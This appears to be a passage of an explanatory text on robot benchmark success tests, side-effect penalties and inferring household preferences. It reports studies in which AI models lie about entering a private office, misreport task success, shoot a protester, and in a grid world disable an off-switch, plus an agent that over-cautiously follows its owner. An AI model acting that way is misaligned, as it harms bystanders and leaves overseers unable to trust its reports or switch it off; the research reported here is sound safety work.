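Vision-language models often misjudge robot attempts, so Song and colleagues had two people check the results independently. Both confirmed all 61 defects. They also checked 50 of the cases that the reviewing model had rejected and found no real defects. With a sample of that size, up to about 6% of all the rejected cases, or roughly seven, could still be real defects.

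Errors the reviewer never saw are a bigger gap. In 385 of the 568 proposed states, the test did not return the predicted verdict, perhaps sometimes because the program failed to build the right scene. The limit of four proposals per task may also have left some errors undiscovered. The figure of 61 is therefore a minimum, and nobody has estimated the full number.

Some of the false positives are also debatable. In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the test returned "done" while the robot was still holding the object. When Song and colleagues let those ten attempts continue with the command to open still in force, the object ended up in the right place every time. The verdict is only slightly early if the policy would have gone on to let go, but wrong if it would have stopped there. The benchmark's results can't distinguish the two cases because the attempt has already ended.

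On average, the audit cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task. The total for all 142 tasks was about $110, or less than $2 per defect.

### Repairing a test

Song and colleagues repaired the tests in three steps. They first replaced indirect signals with physical measurements, so that a gripper counts as having released an object only when its fingers no longer press on it. They then added the conditions that the instruction requires and removed any that it doesn't mention. The test for the bottle now requires shaking, and the test for the two bottles no longer requires them to be at the centre of the table. Finally, they required success to last for one second, so the toppling blocks no longer pass.

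The repaired tests were run on the 61 states that had exposed the defects and on 1,233 expert attempts, all of which passed. A repair can easily make a test too strict, and expert attempts help reveal this, but they can't show that the test accepts valid methods the experts didn't use.

Next, Song and colleagues used both versions of the tests to score the same attempts by existing policies. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of each policy's verdicts changed. The largest change was on RoboDojo, where 9.1% of the verdicts for a policy called VPP changed and its success rate rose from 30.0% to 39.1%. The RoboTwin figures are a better guide to a whole benchmark, because the RoboDojo change came from only ten of 110 attempts, on 11 tasks chosen because the audit had found defects in them.

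The order of the policies did not change on any of the three benchmarks, though some gaps between them did. On RoboDojo, the leader's margin over VPP shrank from six successful attempts to one. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. The policy X-VLA's success rate at clicking a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because the simulator had been reporting contact when the gripper was still up to 2 cm away. Another policy, LingBot-VA, did touch the bell and kept all its successes.

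### A manual audit that did change rankings

Some methods speed up a robot policy by approximating its calculations. This shouldn't make the policy more capable, yet the faster versions sometimes scored higher than the original. To investigate, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, plotted where the objects went against the region that each test accepts, and watched videos only where the plots looked odd. They found 22 bugs and four design limitations in seven benchmarks.

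One RoboTwin instruction is to put a shoe on a mat, but the test also required the toe to point the way it did in the expert demonstrations. The original policy often put the shoe down facing the other way and failed. After Chen and colleagues removed the requirement, the original policy's success rate rose from 65% to 74%, while the rate for one of the faster versions rose only from 68% to 69%.

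In another task, the robot has to pick up bottles and drop them in a bin. A faster version knocked a bottle off the table without ever grasping it, the bottle rolled into the accepted region, and the test returned "done". The researchers added a condition that the gripper must have been directly above that region within the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered it. The faster version's score dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original's stayed at 24%. The new condition might wrongly reject a robot that threw the bottle in from further away.

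Repairing the test put the original policy ahead in both tasks. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that rankings stayed the same. They compared averages over many tasks, mostly for quite different policies, whereas Chen and colleagues compared close variants of one policy on single tasks, where a few verdicts can change the order. A three-point lead on one task could be due to chance anyway.

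Only nine of the 22 bugs were mismatches between the instruction, the test and the demonstrations. Six concerned the way an attempt starts, and seven made it impossible to repeat an evaluation under the same conditions. In LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that tests policies on altered versions of familiar tasks, the instruction for one task was to turn the stove on, but the test required it to be off, because the program took the instruction from an old file name. Fixing the instructions raised the original policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. In a RoboCasa task, an object's starting place and destination could be the same counter, so an attempt could count as a success before the robot moved. Someone who read only the code of the success test could miss both problems.

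### Failures by an agent that had no demonstrations

An agent that works from the instruction alone gives a different kind of evidence, because it hasn't learned the test's hidden requirements by imitating an expert. In *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, wrote its own programs to control simulated robots without seeing demonstrations or the success test. The researchers then read the records of 413 failed attempts on three benchmarks and compared each final state with what the test required.

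They attributed 79 failures to a criterion that the instruction did not state, and 19 to a test that contradicted the instruction. These 98 failures were 24% of those they studied. On LIBERO-PRO, the same two causes accounted for 59 of the 104 failures. Counting all 59 as successes would raise the agent's score there from 87.0% to 94.4%.

The contradictions are easy to recognise. In nine attempts, the agent had to put the left moka pot on the stove, but the goal file, written in a form of BDDL, named the other pot. In one of these attempts, the agent placed the correct pot 1.2 mm from the centre of the burner. In eight more attempts, the agent had to fit a 100 mm wide mug into a 55 mm wide slot.

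The unstated criteria are less clear-cut. In 14 attempts, the agent pulled a drawer out by between 62 and 136 mm and stopped before it hit a bottle, but the test required more than 140 mm. Many people would call the drawer open at 136 mm, but they might not at 62 mm, which is well under half of its 160 mm travel. In seven other attempts, the agent laid a wine bottle along a groove in a rack so that it wouldn't roll off, but the test required the base of the bottle to be in a 22 mm band at the foot of the slope.

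Such requirements are hard to notice from demonstrations. When Chu and colleagues replayed 50 demonstrations of the drawer task, the drawer ended at a median of 156 mm, so a policy that imitated them would usually clear the threshold without anyone learning that it existed. But only 25 of the 50 wine rack demonstrations satisfied that task's test in their final state.

Not all 79 are false negatives. In 17 of them, the agent's own final check was coarser than the test, such as when it judged a drawer shut from depth measurements that couldn't show a small gap. The agent's report isn't enough to settle such cases. In one failed attempt, it reported that both groceries were in the basket when it had packed a tin of tomatoes instead of the alphabet soup. The researchers assigned the causes by reading the records of a single model, and they could not find any false positives because they studied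 only failures.

### Verdicts close to the threshold

A test that uses measurements can also report its margin, which is how far the state was from changing the verdict. If a mug's centre must be less than 30 mm from the plate's centre, the margin is 30 mm minus the actual distance, so a mug at 33 mm has a margin of −3 mm. When several conditions must all hold, the test's margin is the smallest of the conditions' margins.

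In *SPECOLA*, Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) used margins to choose which attempts to inspect in a task with two mugs and two plates. One policy had five failures in 50 attempts, all within 4 mm of the threshold, and in each one both mugs were resting on their plates. Counting these as successes would raise the policy's success rate from 90% to 100%, equal to that of a competitor the benchmark had ranked above it.

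The same test also accepted attempts too early. Mensah and Kress-Gazit reran another policy's 47 successes and let the robot continue for a second after the first "done". The goal held for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one attempt, a mug touched its plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted the mug 26.5 mm. The other 31 successes are doubtful but not proven failures, because the robot might have finished the job later in some of them.

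### Deciding what the instruction means

These benchmarks consist mostly of short, concrete tasks, such as putting a stapler on a mat. Song and colleagues also counted a defect only when the pictures made the disagreement clear. This helps explain why both annotators confirmed all 61 defects. They would probably agree less often about whether a room is clean.

When a test and its instruction disagree, someone has to decide which is at fault, even in short tasks. One RoboTwin instruction said only to grab a red block with the left arm, but its test also required the robot to pass the block to the other arm and put it on a pad. Chen and colleagues changed that test to match the instruction. For a task about arranging blocks by size, they kept the test and rewrote the instruction, which had left out part of the ordering rule. Both choices are defensible, but they depend on a judgement about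 what the benchmark's makers wanted.

Removing every condition that the instruction doesn't mention suits this kind of task, because nobody has an obvious reason to care whether two bottles are over the centre of the table. If a test for packing lunches required the refrigerator door to be shut, the same rule would remove that condition, though most people would want to keep it.

### A procedure for checking a test

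The table for two, with a plate, a fork and a knife at each of two seats, can serve as the example.

1. Ask someone who hasn't seen the code to write down what the instruction requires. List what the code accepts separately, and treat every difference as a possible error.
2. Run the test on the untouched starting scene, where it should return "not done", and on the final states of several expert demonstrations. Check that the robot receives the instruction you think it does.
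3. Build unfinished states by leaving out one requirement at a time. Remove one fork, put both forks at the same seat, leave a plate in the gripper just above its spot, or balance a knife so that it is about to fall.
4. Build valid alternatives that the expert never uses, such as a different pair of seats, the plates swapped, or every item at the edge of its acceptable area.
5. Show pictures of these states to someone who hasn't seen the code, and let them answer "unsure". If they are often unsure, the instruction needs a decision from whoever gave it before anyone changes the code.
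6. Repair the measurements first, then the conditions, and then the time for which success must last. Keep all the states from steps 2 to 5 and run them again after every change.
7. Once real attempts are available, inspect the ones closest to a threshold and any success that doesn't last a second. Inspect some successes and failures at random as well, and publish how many verdicts were wrong. If 60 randomly chosen successes contain no errors, it is reasonable to conclude that fewer than about 5% of the test's "done" verdicts on that policy are false.

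## Conditions that the instruction leaves unsaid

Suppose someone tells a robot to clear the living-room floor, where a phone, a toy car and a sweet wrapper are lying. The obvious hand-written test has one line:

```
done:  no movable object is on the floor
```

A robot passes if it puts the phone and the car on a shelf and throws the wrapper away. It also passes if it drops all three down the rubbish chute. The test measures the floor correctly and its condition matches the wording of the instruction, so an audit that compares the condition with the wording could easily find nothing to repair. The second pass is still a false positive, because hardly anyone who gave this instruction would accept losing the phone.

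Training a robot on this test would make it likely to lose the phone, because at the discount used earlier, dumping everything in 10 steps is worth about 0.91, while sorting in 30 steps is worth only about 0.75. The lost phone is a side effect, a change to the world that was not part of the instruction and that someone may mind.

Current tests cover few side effects. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models control a simulated humanoid, and each task has a short success condition. When watering plants, the robot must give every pot at least 60 ml and spill at most 20%. When making pour-over coffee, it may spill at most 5%. The laundry task requires only that every piece is in the drum. This omission has hardly affected the scores so far, because no model finished with any laundry in the machine. It will matter more once robots can load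 the machine but knock over a chair on the way.

### Why a list of prohibitions doesn't end

An instruction can forbid a particular bad result, but it is hard to list them all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that gets reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract reward for knocking over the vase, but there may be many other kinds of damage to account for, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging a wall. If the designer forgets one, the robot is rewarded as if that damage didn't matter.

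Prohibitions also need exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, an office-cleaning robot should treat stray candy wrappers differently from stray cellphones. If both were on the living-room floor, a rule against throwing anything away would save the phone, but the wrapper would end up on the shelf. A rule that protects only valuable things needs a definition of "valuable", and a child's drawing might not meet it.

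Some of the conditions concern what the robot does along the way rather than the end state. Amodei and colleagues would prefer that a cleaning robot keep its water bucket out of rooms with delicate electronics, even when it doesn't plan to use the water there. If nothing spills, the room looks the same afterwards, so the risk would be visible only in a recording.

Requiring instead that nothing else change would be too strict, because putting a phone on a shelf changes the shelf, and people move around and use things while the robot works. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state would resist all changes, including those made by people. This difficulty is related to the frame problem, a much older problem in artificial intelligence of having to specify what stays the same as well as what changes.

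Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) concede in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a list of unstated conditions can be good enough for a robot that does a few tasks in a few places. They looked for a general penalty for side effects because lists take a lot of human work and are unlikely to keep up as environments become more varied.

### Penalising lost options

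Their idea is to subtract something from the reward whenever the agent makes states of the world unreachable. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For d, they propose relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

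In the simplest version, R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

The agent's behavior depends on which state is chosen as the baseline, s′. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it, because eating is irreversible. If s′ is instead the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. An agent told to rescue a vase from a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had not acted.

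Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing for that one step, so that the agent is penalized for each loss only once, when it causes it. They also simulate what would happen if the agent then stayed idle, because a vase that it has just put on a conveyor belt is still intact but may break later.

If each of the three objects is on the living-room floor, on the shelf or down the chute, and we ignore the robot's own position, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible arrangements. The robot can move objects between the floor and the shelf but can't get anything back from the chute.

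| Objects down the chute | Arrangements still reachable | Total penalty before multiplying by β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 18/27, or 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 24/27, or 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 26/27, or 0.96 |

Shelving everything carries no penalty, so with a suitable β the robot keeps the phone. It also keeps the wrapper, because the formula counts arrangements and ignores which objects people value.

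The penalty causes a problem when the task itself requires an irreversible change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette. They propose setting the penalty's weight, β, so that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

That works in some cases. Suppose the test also requires the wrapper to be down the chute. Ignoring the discounting of the penalties, sorting then earns 0.75 − 0.67β and dumping everything earns 0.91 − 0.96β. Sorting is the best choice when β is between roughly 0.55 and 1.1. Above that range, doing nothing is better.

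Suppose the toy car is broken and should go down the chute too. The penalty for sorting is then 0.89β, and losing the phone as well adds only 0.07β. Sorting beats dumping only if β is above 2.2 and beats doing nothing only if β is below about 0.85, so no value of β makes sorting the best choice. One could give more weight to arrangements in which the phone is still available, but then someone has to know that the phone matters, and the general penalty was supposed to remove that requirement.

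Sometimes there is no harmless way to do a task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. If there is no other route, someone has to decide whether moving the box is worth a dirty rug.

### Penalising changed abilities

Attainable utility preservation replaces the count of reachable states with a set of extra goals that the agent doesn't pursue. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure how much each action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

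penalty(s, a) = sum over extra goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's reward becomes

r − λ · penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

where scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, and λ is again a weight.

Suppose a robot has three extra goals, and after doing nothing for a step it could still earn 10, 8 and 2 on them. The scale is the sum of these values, 20. Dropping the phone down the chute makes the first goal impossible, so the values become 0, 8 and 2, and the penalty divided by the scale is 10/20. Putting the phone on a shelf might lower the first value only to 9, which gives 1/20. With λ = 0.67, the main setting in the paper, the robot loses 0.34 for the chute and 0.03 for the shelf.

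The penalty also applies when the robot gains an ability. If it picks up a key that raises the third value from 2 to 6, it loses 0.13. Turner and colleagues count increases because an agent can achieve more while it is running. If only decreases counted, an agent that expected people to switch it off could hide from them without penalty.

The extra goals need not resemble anything people want. In the experiments, each goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to each state of a small grid world, and five such goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. *Conservative Agency* attributes this to overlap between the abilities that different goals require. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and the goal the designer forgot to state is probably one of them.

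The method can miss delayed effects. In one grid world, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the switch. Comparing one step of action with one step of inaction gave a penalty of 1 for disabling it. Comparing disabling the switch with being switched off would have given a penalty of 250 at the paper's setting of γ. The version that learned without a model of its world disabled the switch. Agents that can predict several steps ahead can make the longer comparison.

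If λ is too large, the agent doesn't do its task. Reaching the goal ended the attempt and any chance of achieving the extra goals, so the penalty equalled the whole scale and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, that reward was negative and the agent never finished. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running, and obtains a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows any scoring function in place of the Q values. This is a better way to choose λ, but someone must still decide which outcomes are undesirable.

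### Inferring preferences from the room

Both penalties apply to changes that people want as well as to those they don't. Shah's idea was to look instead at how people have already arranged the place. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the simplest example, in which a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. People have presumably avoided walking on the carpet, so the robot should too, even though it never saw them avoid it.

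Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into a calculation. They assume that a person, Alice, has been acting in the environment for T steps and usually takes the better action when the difference is large. Her preferences are a set of weights θ on features of the scene, such as the number of broken vases. For each candidate θ, the program adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state s₀:

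p(s₀ | θ) = sum over possible pasts of p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

The method then looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, called θ_Alice. The robot acts on θ_Alice + λθ_task, where θ_task represents the instruction and λ is its weight.

An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it if she has had more chances to break it. As a simplified case, suppose she has crossed a hall with the vase in it 20 times, and the vase is intact. If she didn't care about it, she would break it on one crossing in ten, and if she did, on one in a hundred. The chance of an intact vase is then 0.9²⁰, or 12%, if she doesn't care and 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if she does. A robot that began with even odds should now assign an 87% probability that she cares. After a single crossing, the probability would be only 52%. If Alice never went near the vase, it would be intact either way, and the robot would learn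 nothing about whether she cares.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small grid worlds. The table gives the results when the program knew where Alice had started.

| Robot's reward | Vase in its path | Toy train | Apples to pick | Train needs battery, stated | Train needs battery, unstated | Vase that Alice never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | fails | fails | fails | succeeds | fails | fails |
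| Penalty for any change | succeeds | fails | fails | only with a small penalty | fails | succeeds |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | succeeds | fails | only with a small penalty | fails | succeeds |
| Preferences inferred from the scene | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

When penalized for any change, the robot immediately broke a moving toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. The battery cases are the best argument for inference, because the train needs a new battery to keep running and both general penalties count using a battery as damage. The program inferred from a running train and a missing battery that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, which was wrong but did no harm here.

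In the last column, the robot broke the vase. This is a weakness, since a robot often goes where its owner doesn't. When the program considered every possible starting place for Alice, some of her possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it.

The program also has to assume a value for T. If it assumes that Alice has been there longer than she has, it still tends to work out what not to do. But it may conclude that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't care much for apples.

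The more basic difficulty for household instructions is that the starting state may be the problem. People say "clear the floor" because the floor isn't how they want it. Yet by the arithmetic above, a toy car that has lain there for 20 days, with a chance every day to pick it up, is evidence that its owner likes it there. Shah and colleagues recognise that θ_Alice will usually favour the status quo while the instruction asks for a change. A large enough λ makes the instruction outweigh that preference for the floor, but the instruction doesn't cover the table. A half-finished jigsaw and four dirty cups may have been there equally long, the jigsaw because someone is working on it and the cups because nobody has washed them yet. If a child or a guest left the cups, a model that includes only Alice starts from a false assumption. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot might do better to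 tell Alice about such conflicts and ask her.

The original method also needed hand-chosen features, a known model of how the world behaves and a world small enough to simulate every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this with learned models that work backwards from the present state. In a physics simulator, the program reproduced a specific movement skill after seeing a single state from it. A simulated body is much more complex than a grid world, but still much simpler than a family's living room.

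### Common sense in text and in a simulated room

Language models may make much of this unnecessary if, when controlling a robot, they use what they have learned about what people mind. They learned it from an enormous amount of text, and nobody has to tell a current model that a phone doesn't belong in the rubbish.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested this in December 2026 in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. The two lead authors did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In one version of each scenario, the model read a description of the situation and answered in text. In the other, it controlled a simulated robot.

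The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so these are not real-world rates. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so chance could move it by about ten percentage points, but a different choice of scenario could move it much further. The contrast between the text and robot results is more informative than either figure, because the situations were the same. It suggests that someone who checks a model's common sense only in writing can badly overestimate how safely it will act.

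The knife result also shows the limits of adding more rules. If a model fails to recognise what is in front of it, it may not realise that a rule against giving knives to toddlers applies.

The office denials make the robot's own account less reliable as evidence. In the grocery example from the OpenRUA study, the agent reported success with the wrong tin in the basket, which may have been an honest mistake. In the office case, the model gave an answer that it knew or suspected was false. A test of the final state might not catch this either, because walking through an office may leave no trace. The builder needs a record of where the robot went, from a source that the model can't edit.

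In a much more extreme experiment, described in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models to deliver a package with a simulated robot that also had a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs and then carried on with the delivery. Three of the models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone. A test that checked only whether the package arrived would not measure that difference. Few homes will have an armed robot, but the omission is the same as with the phone and the chute.

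### When unstated wishes conflict

In the cases so far, there was a right answer that the test left out. In another scene from the same experiment, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Most people would want the robot to do something, but they might not agree on what.

Milder conflicts are common in ordinary households. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, collected 8,707 household scenes with 59,612 possible actions, about seven per scene. In one scene, the hallway floor is wet and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop up the water before someone slips or attend to the woman, and each action gives priority to a different value.

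Language models and an image generator produced the scenes from the attributes of real survey respondents in 64 countries. For every action, a model wrote how each person affected might react, and another step extracted the value the action served. Filters and a manual check of the images removed almost half of the 16,000 original scenarios.

Ten vision-language models then chose what the robot should do next. By default, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the prompt told them to prioritise a value that conflicted with their default, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time on average. A random choice among seven actions with one correct answer would be wrong 86% of the time. Han and colleagues attribute the errors partly to models failing to recognise which action serves the value and partly to difficulty in departing from their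 default.

In these tests, models chose from a written list, and models also wrote the reactions that determine which answer is correct. The results provide little evidence about what real families want or how often such conflicts arise, but they suggest that adding a sentence such as "put privacy first" to the instruction is an unreliable way to supply a missing condition.

Some conflicts are only about order. A robot could mop the hallway and then sit with the woman, and the result might satisfy everyone, even if she would have liked company sooner. There are other conflicts that the robot can't resolve by doing both. In another scene, the robot is clearing a storage area to make room for a shelving unit, and it arrives with an empty bin while a woman is absorbed in a box of mementos. Suppose her husband asked for the space. If the robot takes the box away, he gets his shelves but she loses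 her letters. Leaving the box would keep her content, but the storage area wouldn't be clear.

As with the two hosts and their trays of hors d'oeuvres, the couple's goal sets may share no state, so merging them into one test doesn't help. Recording a separate verdict for each person is more informative. The test should also require the robot to leave the box alone until the couple agree, since they can still clear the space tomorrow but can't recover discarded letters.

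## Finding out what a particular person wants

The woman absorbed in her box of mementos never told the robot to leave the box alone. The robot could have found out that she wanted this by watching her, by checking records of how the household treats such boxes, or by asking her. Watching takes none of her time, but the robot can misinterpret what it sees. Records of a household's habits take effort to collect and go out of date, and every question interrupts someone.

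### What the speaker is doing

If someone standing at the kitchen sink in rubber gloves asks, "Can you bring me a cup?", they probably mean the dirty cup in the living room. Someone at the bathroom sink who asks the same thing probably wants a clean one, so the two goal sets hardly overlap. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that people leave out whatever their surroundings and actions already make clear.

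*HandMeThat* (Wan, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2023) is an early test of this skill. It simulates a home with more than 200 movable objects, which the robot reads about in text. In one episode, a woman takes fruit out of the refrigerator, puts it on the countertop and asks the robot to hand her "that one on the table", meaning the knife.

The woman is a program with a hidden goal, which comes from the BEHAVIOR chores. When she needs help, she chooses a request m with a probability proportional to

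exp(3U(m) − 1.5n(m))

where U(m) is the average number of steps the help would save her and n(m) is the number of details in the request, such as "knife" or "in the sink". An extra detail therefore makes a request more likely only if it saves more than half a step. She then drops any details that a sensible listener who knew her goal could fill in, and sometimes says only "bring me that".

The episodes have four levels of difficulty. The table gives success rates when the listener could see the whole scene.

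| Level | What the listener needs | People | Simple rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the words alone | 92% | 94.9% | 22.4% |
| 2 | the words and her goal | 80% | 28.1% | 6.8% |
| 3 | also a reason why she chose those words | 36% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| 4 | information that neither her words nor her actions supply | 16% | 17.8% | 5.5% |

The simple rule is to assume that she wants the same kind of object as the ones she has just handled. It works well when the words are enough to work out what she wants, but badly when her goal also matters. We can't infer much about current language models from a network this old.

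The results for people are the most useful, although they come from only 25 episodes per level. People found the right object in 36% of level 3 episodes, so the evidence is often not enough to identify it. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these episodes cannot be solved, partly because their simulated speaker assumes that the listener already knows her goal. Someone who has watched her pack fruit for a picnic cannot tell whether she will want milk or juice next. The environment allows clarifying questions, but the researchers didn't let people ask any because the models they tested couldn't.

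In the tasks that Min and colleagues designed, the speaker moves while the robot works. A person asks for a cup, mentions washing their face and starts to walk away. If the house has two bathrooms, the robot should watch which one the person enters, but if there is only one, following the person wastes time.

The better of the two agents used GPT-4o for planning. With perfect object recognition, it succeeded in 75% of the ambiguous tasks but only 15% of the clear ones. Every 20 steps, it judged whether it had enough evidence of where the person was going, and it tended to decide that it didn't, even when only one destination was plausible.

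Some of that gap comes from the success test, which counts a clear task as failed if the agent follows the person for more than 50 steps, in which the simulated person walks about 4 metres. An agent that follows for 5 metres and then delivers the cup therefore fails, though many people would be satisfied. The limit is defensible, because a robot that trails its owner around the house is a nuisance, but the instruction doesn't state this condition either. The 15% therefore reflects excessive caution as well as undelivered cups.

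### Looking before acting

Sometimes the robot can find the missing information by searching its surroundings. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) treats the goal set as hidden, so the robot has to work out what counts as success while also working out where things are. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it reports completion in a goal state, −1 if it reports completion in any other state, and 0 for every other action. Later rewards count for less, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

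Under this scoring, a robot can gain by looking more closely before it reports, if the look is short enough. Suppose it is 80% sure that it has reached a goal state. Reporting now is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If a closer look would make it 95% sure, reporting afterwards would be worth 0.9 before discounting for the delay. With γ = 0.99, the look is worthwhile if it takes no more than about 40 actions.

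Exact calculation over every possible goal and scene is infeasible, so the CLUE system has a language model keep a written account of what the robot has confirmed, what it suspects, what it has ruled out and what it still needs to find out. In one task, a four-legged Spot robot has to find the barrel with hazardous contents in a place it has never seen. It searches its map for anything that resembles a barrel and gets three candidates. The first is not a barrel, and tarpaulins cover the other two. The robot pulls off the tarpaulins, reads the signs underneath and reports which barrel holds dangerous chemicals.

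Ravichandran and colleagues ran 15 such tasks on the real robot, indoors and outdoors, once each. CLUE completed 13. The same robot completed 14 when it received step-by-step instructions, and 3 when it had to plan everything from its first search of the map. The gap between 13 and 3 is much too large to be luck, but the difference between 13 and 14 means little with one attempt per task. Completing 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%.

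Looking during the task worked better than relying on a detailed map made in advance. CLUE succeeded in seven of the nine laboratory tasks, while a system that searched a map with a written description of every object succeeded in two. The descriptions were generic because the program that wrote them had no information about the task, and the map couldn't show what was under a tarpaulin.

In one of CLUE's two failures, the robot failed to grasp an object. In the other, someone said they needed something to carry a robot outside, and CLUE suggested a packing box when the researchers had a cart in mind. A robot can learn whether a barrel's contents are dangerous by reading the sign on it. It could not have learned by looking that a box wouldn't do, because that depends on the person who has to carry it.

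### Where most people would put things

For tidying, much of the missing information is about where things belong. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) asked 372 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where household objects belong. Each person saw an object and a room, such as a salt shaker and a kitchen, and sorted the room's surfaces into three groups: where the object belongs after tidying, where it turns up before tidying, and where it would be unlikely at any time. They also ranked the surfaces in the first two groups. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room, and the survey took 1,633 hours.

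The resulting benchmark, Housekeep, puts a robot in an untidy simulated house without telling it what is out of place. A place counts as correct for an object if more than half of the people who judged it said so. The correct placements therefore reflect majority opinion among people who don't live in the house, rather than the preferences of a particular resident.

The majority was often not large. Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which usually means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.60. This overstates the agreement, because they dropped the two answers in every ten that differed most from the rest before calculating it. People largely agreed about tools, stationery and sports equipment, which have obvious places,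 but agreed less about fruit, medicines and packaged food.

Kant and colleagues also ran their benchmark with an ideal agent that knew the survey results and put every misplaced object somewhere the majority approved of. It completed every task, but on average only about 65% of the people surveyed agreed with where it had put an object. If one person's opinions about different objects were independent, that person would approve of all four placements in a typical episode only about 18% of the time (0.65⁴).

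The benchmark's actual robot did far worse. Guided by RoBERTa, an early language model, it correctly placed 30% of objects of familiar kinds and 23% of unfamiliar ones. A current model would probably guess the majority's answer much more often. But even a model that always guessed it could not get past the 65%, because the remaining errors come from people disagreeing with each other.

### Where this household puts things

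TidyBot (2023) learns one person's preferences from a few examples they give of where particular objects go. A language model summarises the examples as general rules, and the robot applies the rules to objects it hasn't encountered before.

Suppose a man keeps cough syrup and plasters in the bathroom cabinet, and vitamins and protein powder in a kitchen cupboard. A model might summarise this as "remedies in the bathroom, supplements in the kitchen". That rule puts aspirin in the bathroom, which is probably right, but it also puts his blood pressure tablets there. The four examples fit another rule equally well, that anything he takes every day stays in the kitchen, which would put the tablets there instead. The examples can't show which rule is right, because the rules differ only on other objects. But the man can read "remedies in the bathroom" and say that his tablets are an exception.

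More recent tests tell the robot the household's habits directly and measure whether it can use them. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a room from a real home in simulation and varies it to make 50 layouts. For "tidy the room", the robot gets a written household memory that states where belongings go and how the family sorts its waste. The robot has to find misplaced items itself. For example, it has to find a cap on the sofa, work out that it belongs on the coat rack, and take it there.

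The benchmark also requires the robot to leave correctly placed objects undisturbed. A robot that infers preferences from the room's initial state can't always tell which objects those are, but with a record of where things belong, it can tell for every object the record covers. The robot can also lose credit for a finished placement if it later knocks the object away.

Other tasks depend on who is involved. When Alex is coming to visit, the robot should look up what he usually has, serve him those snacks (Sprite and Oreos), and leave the others on the shelf. When Emma is leaving for work, she needs her wallet and power bank.

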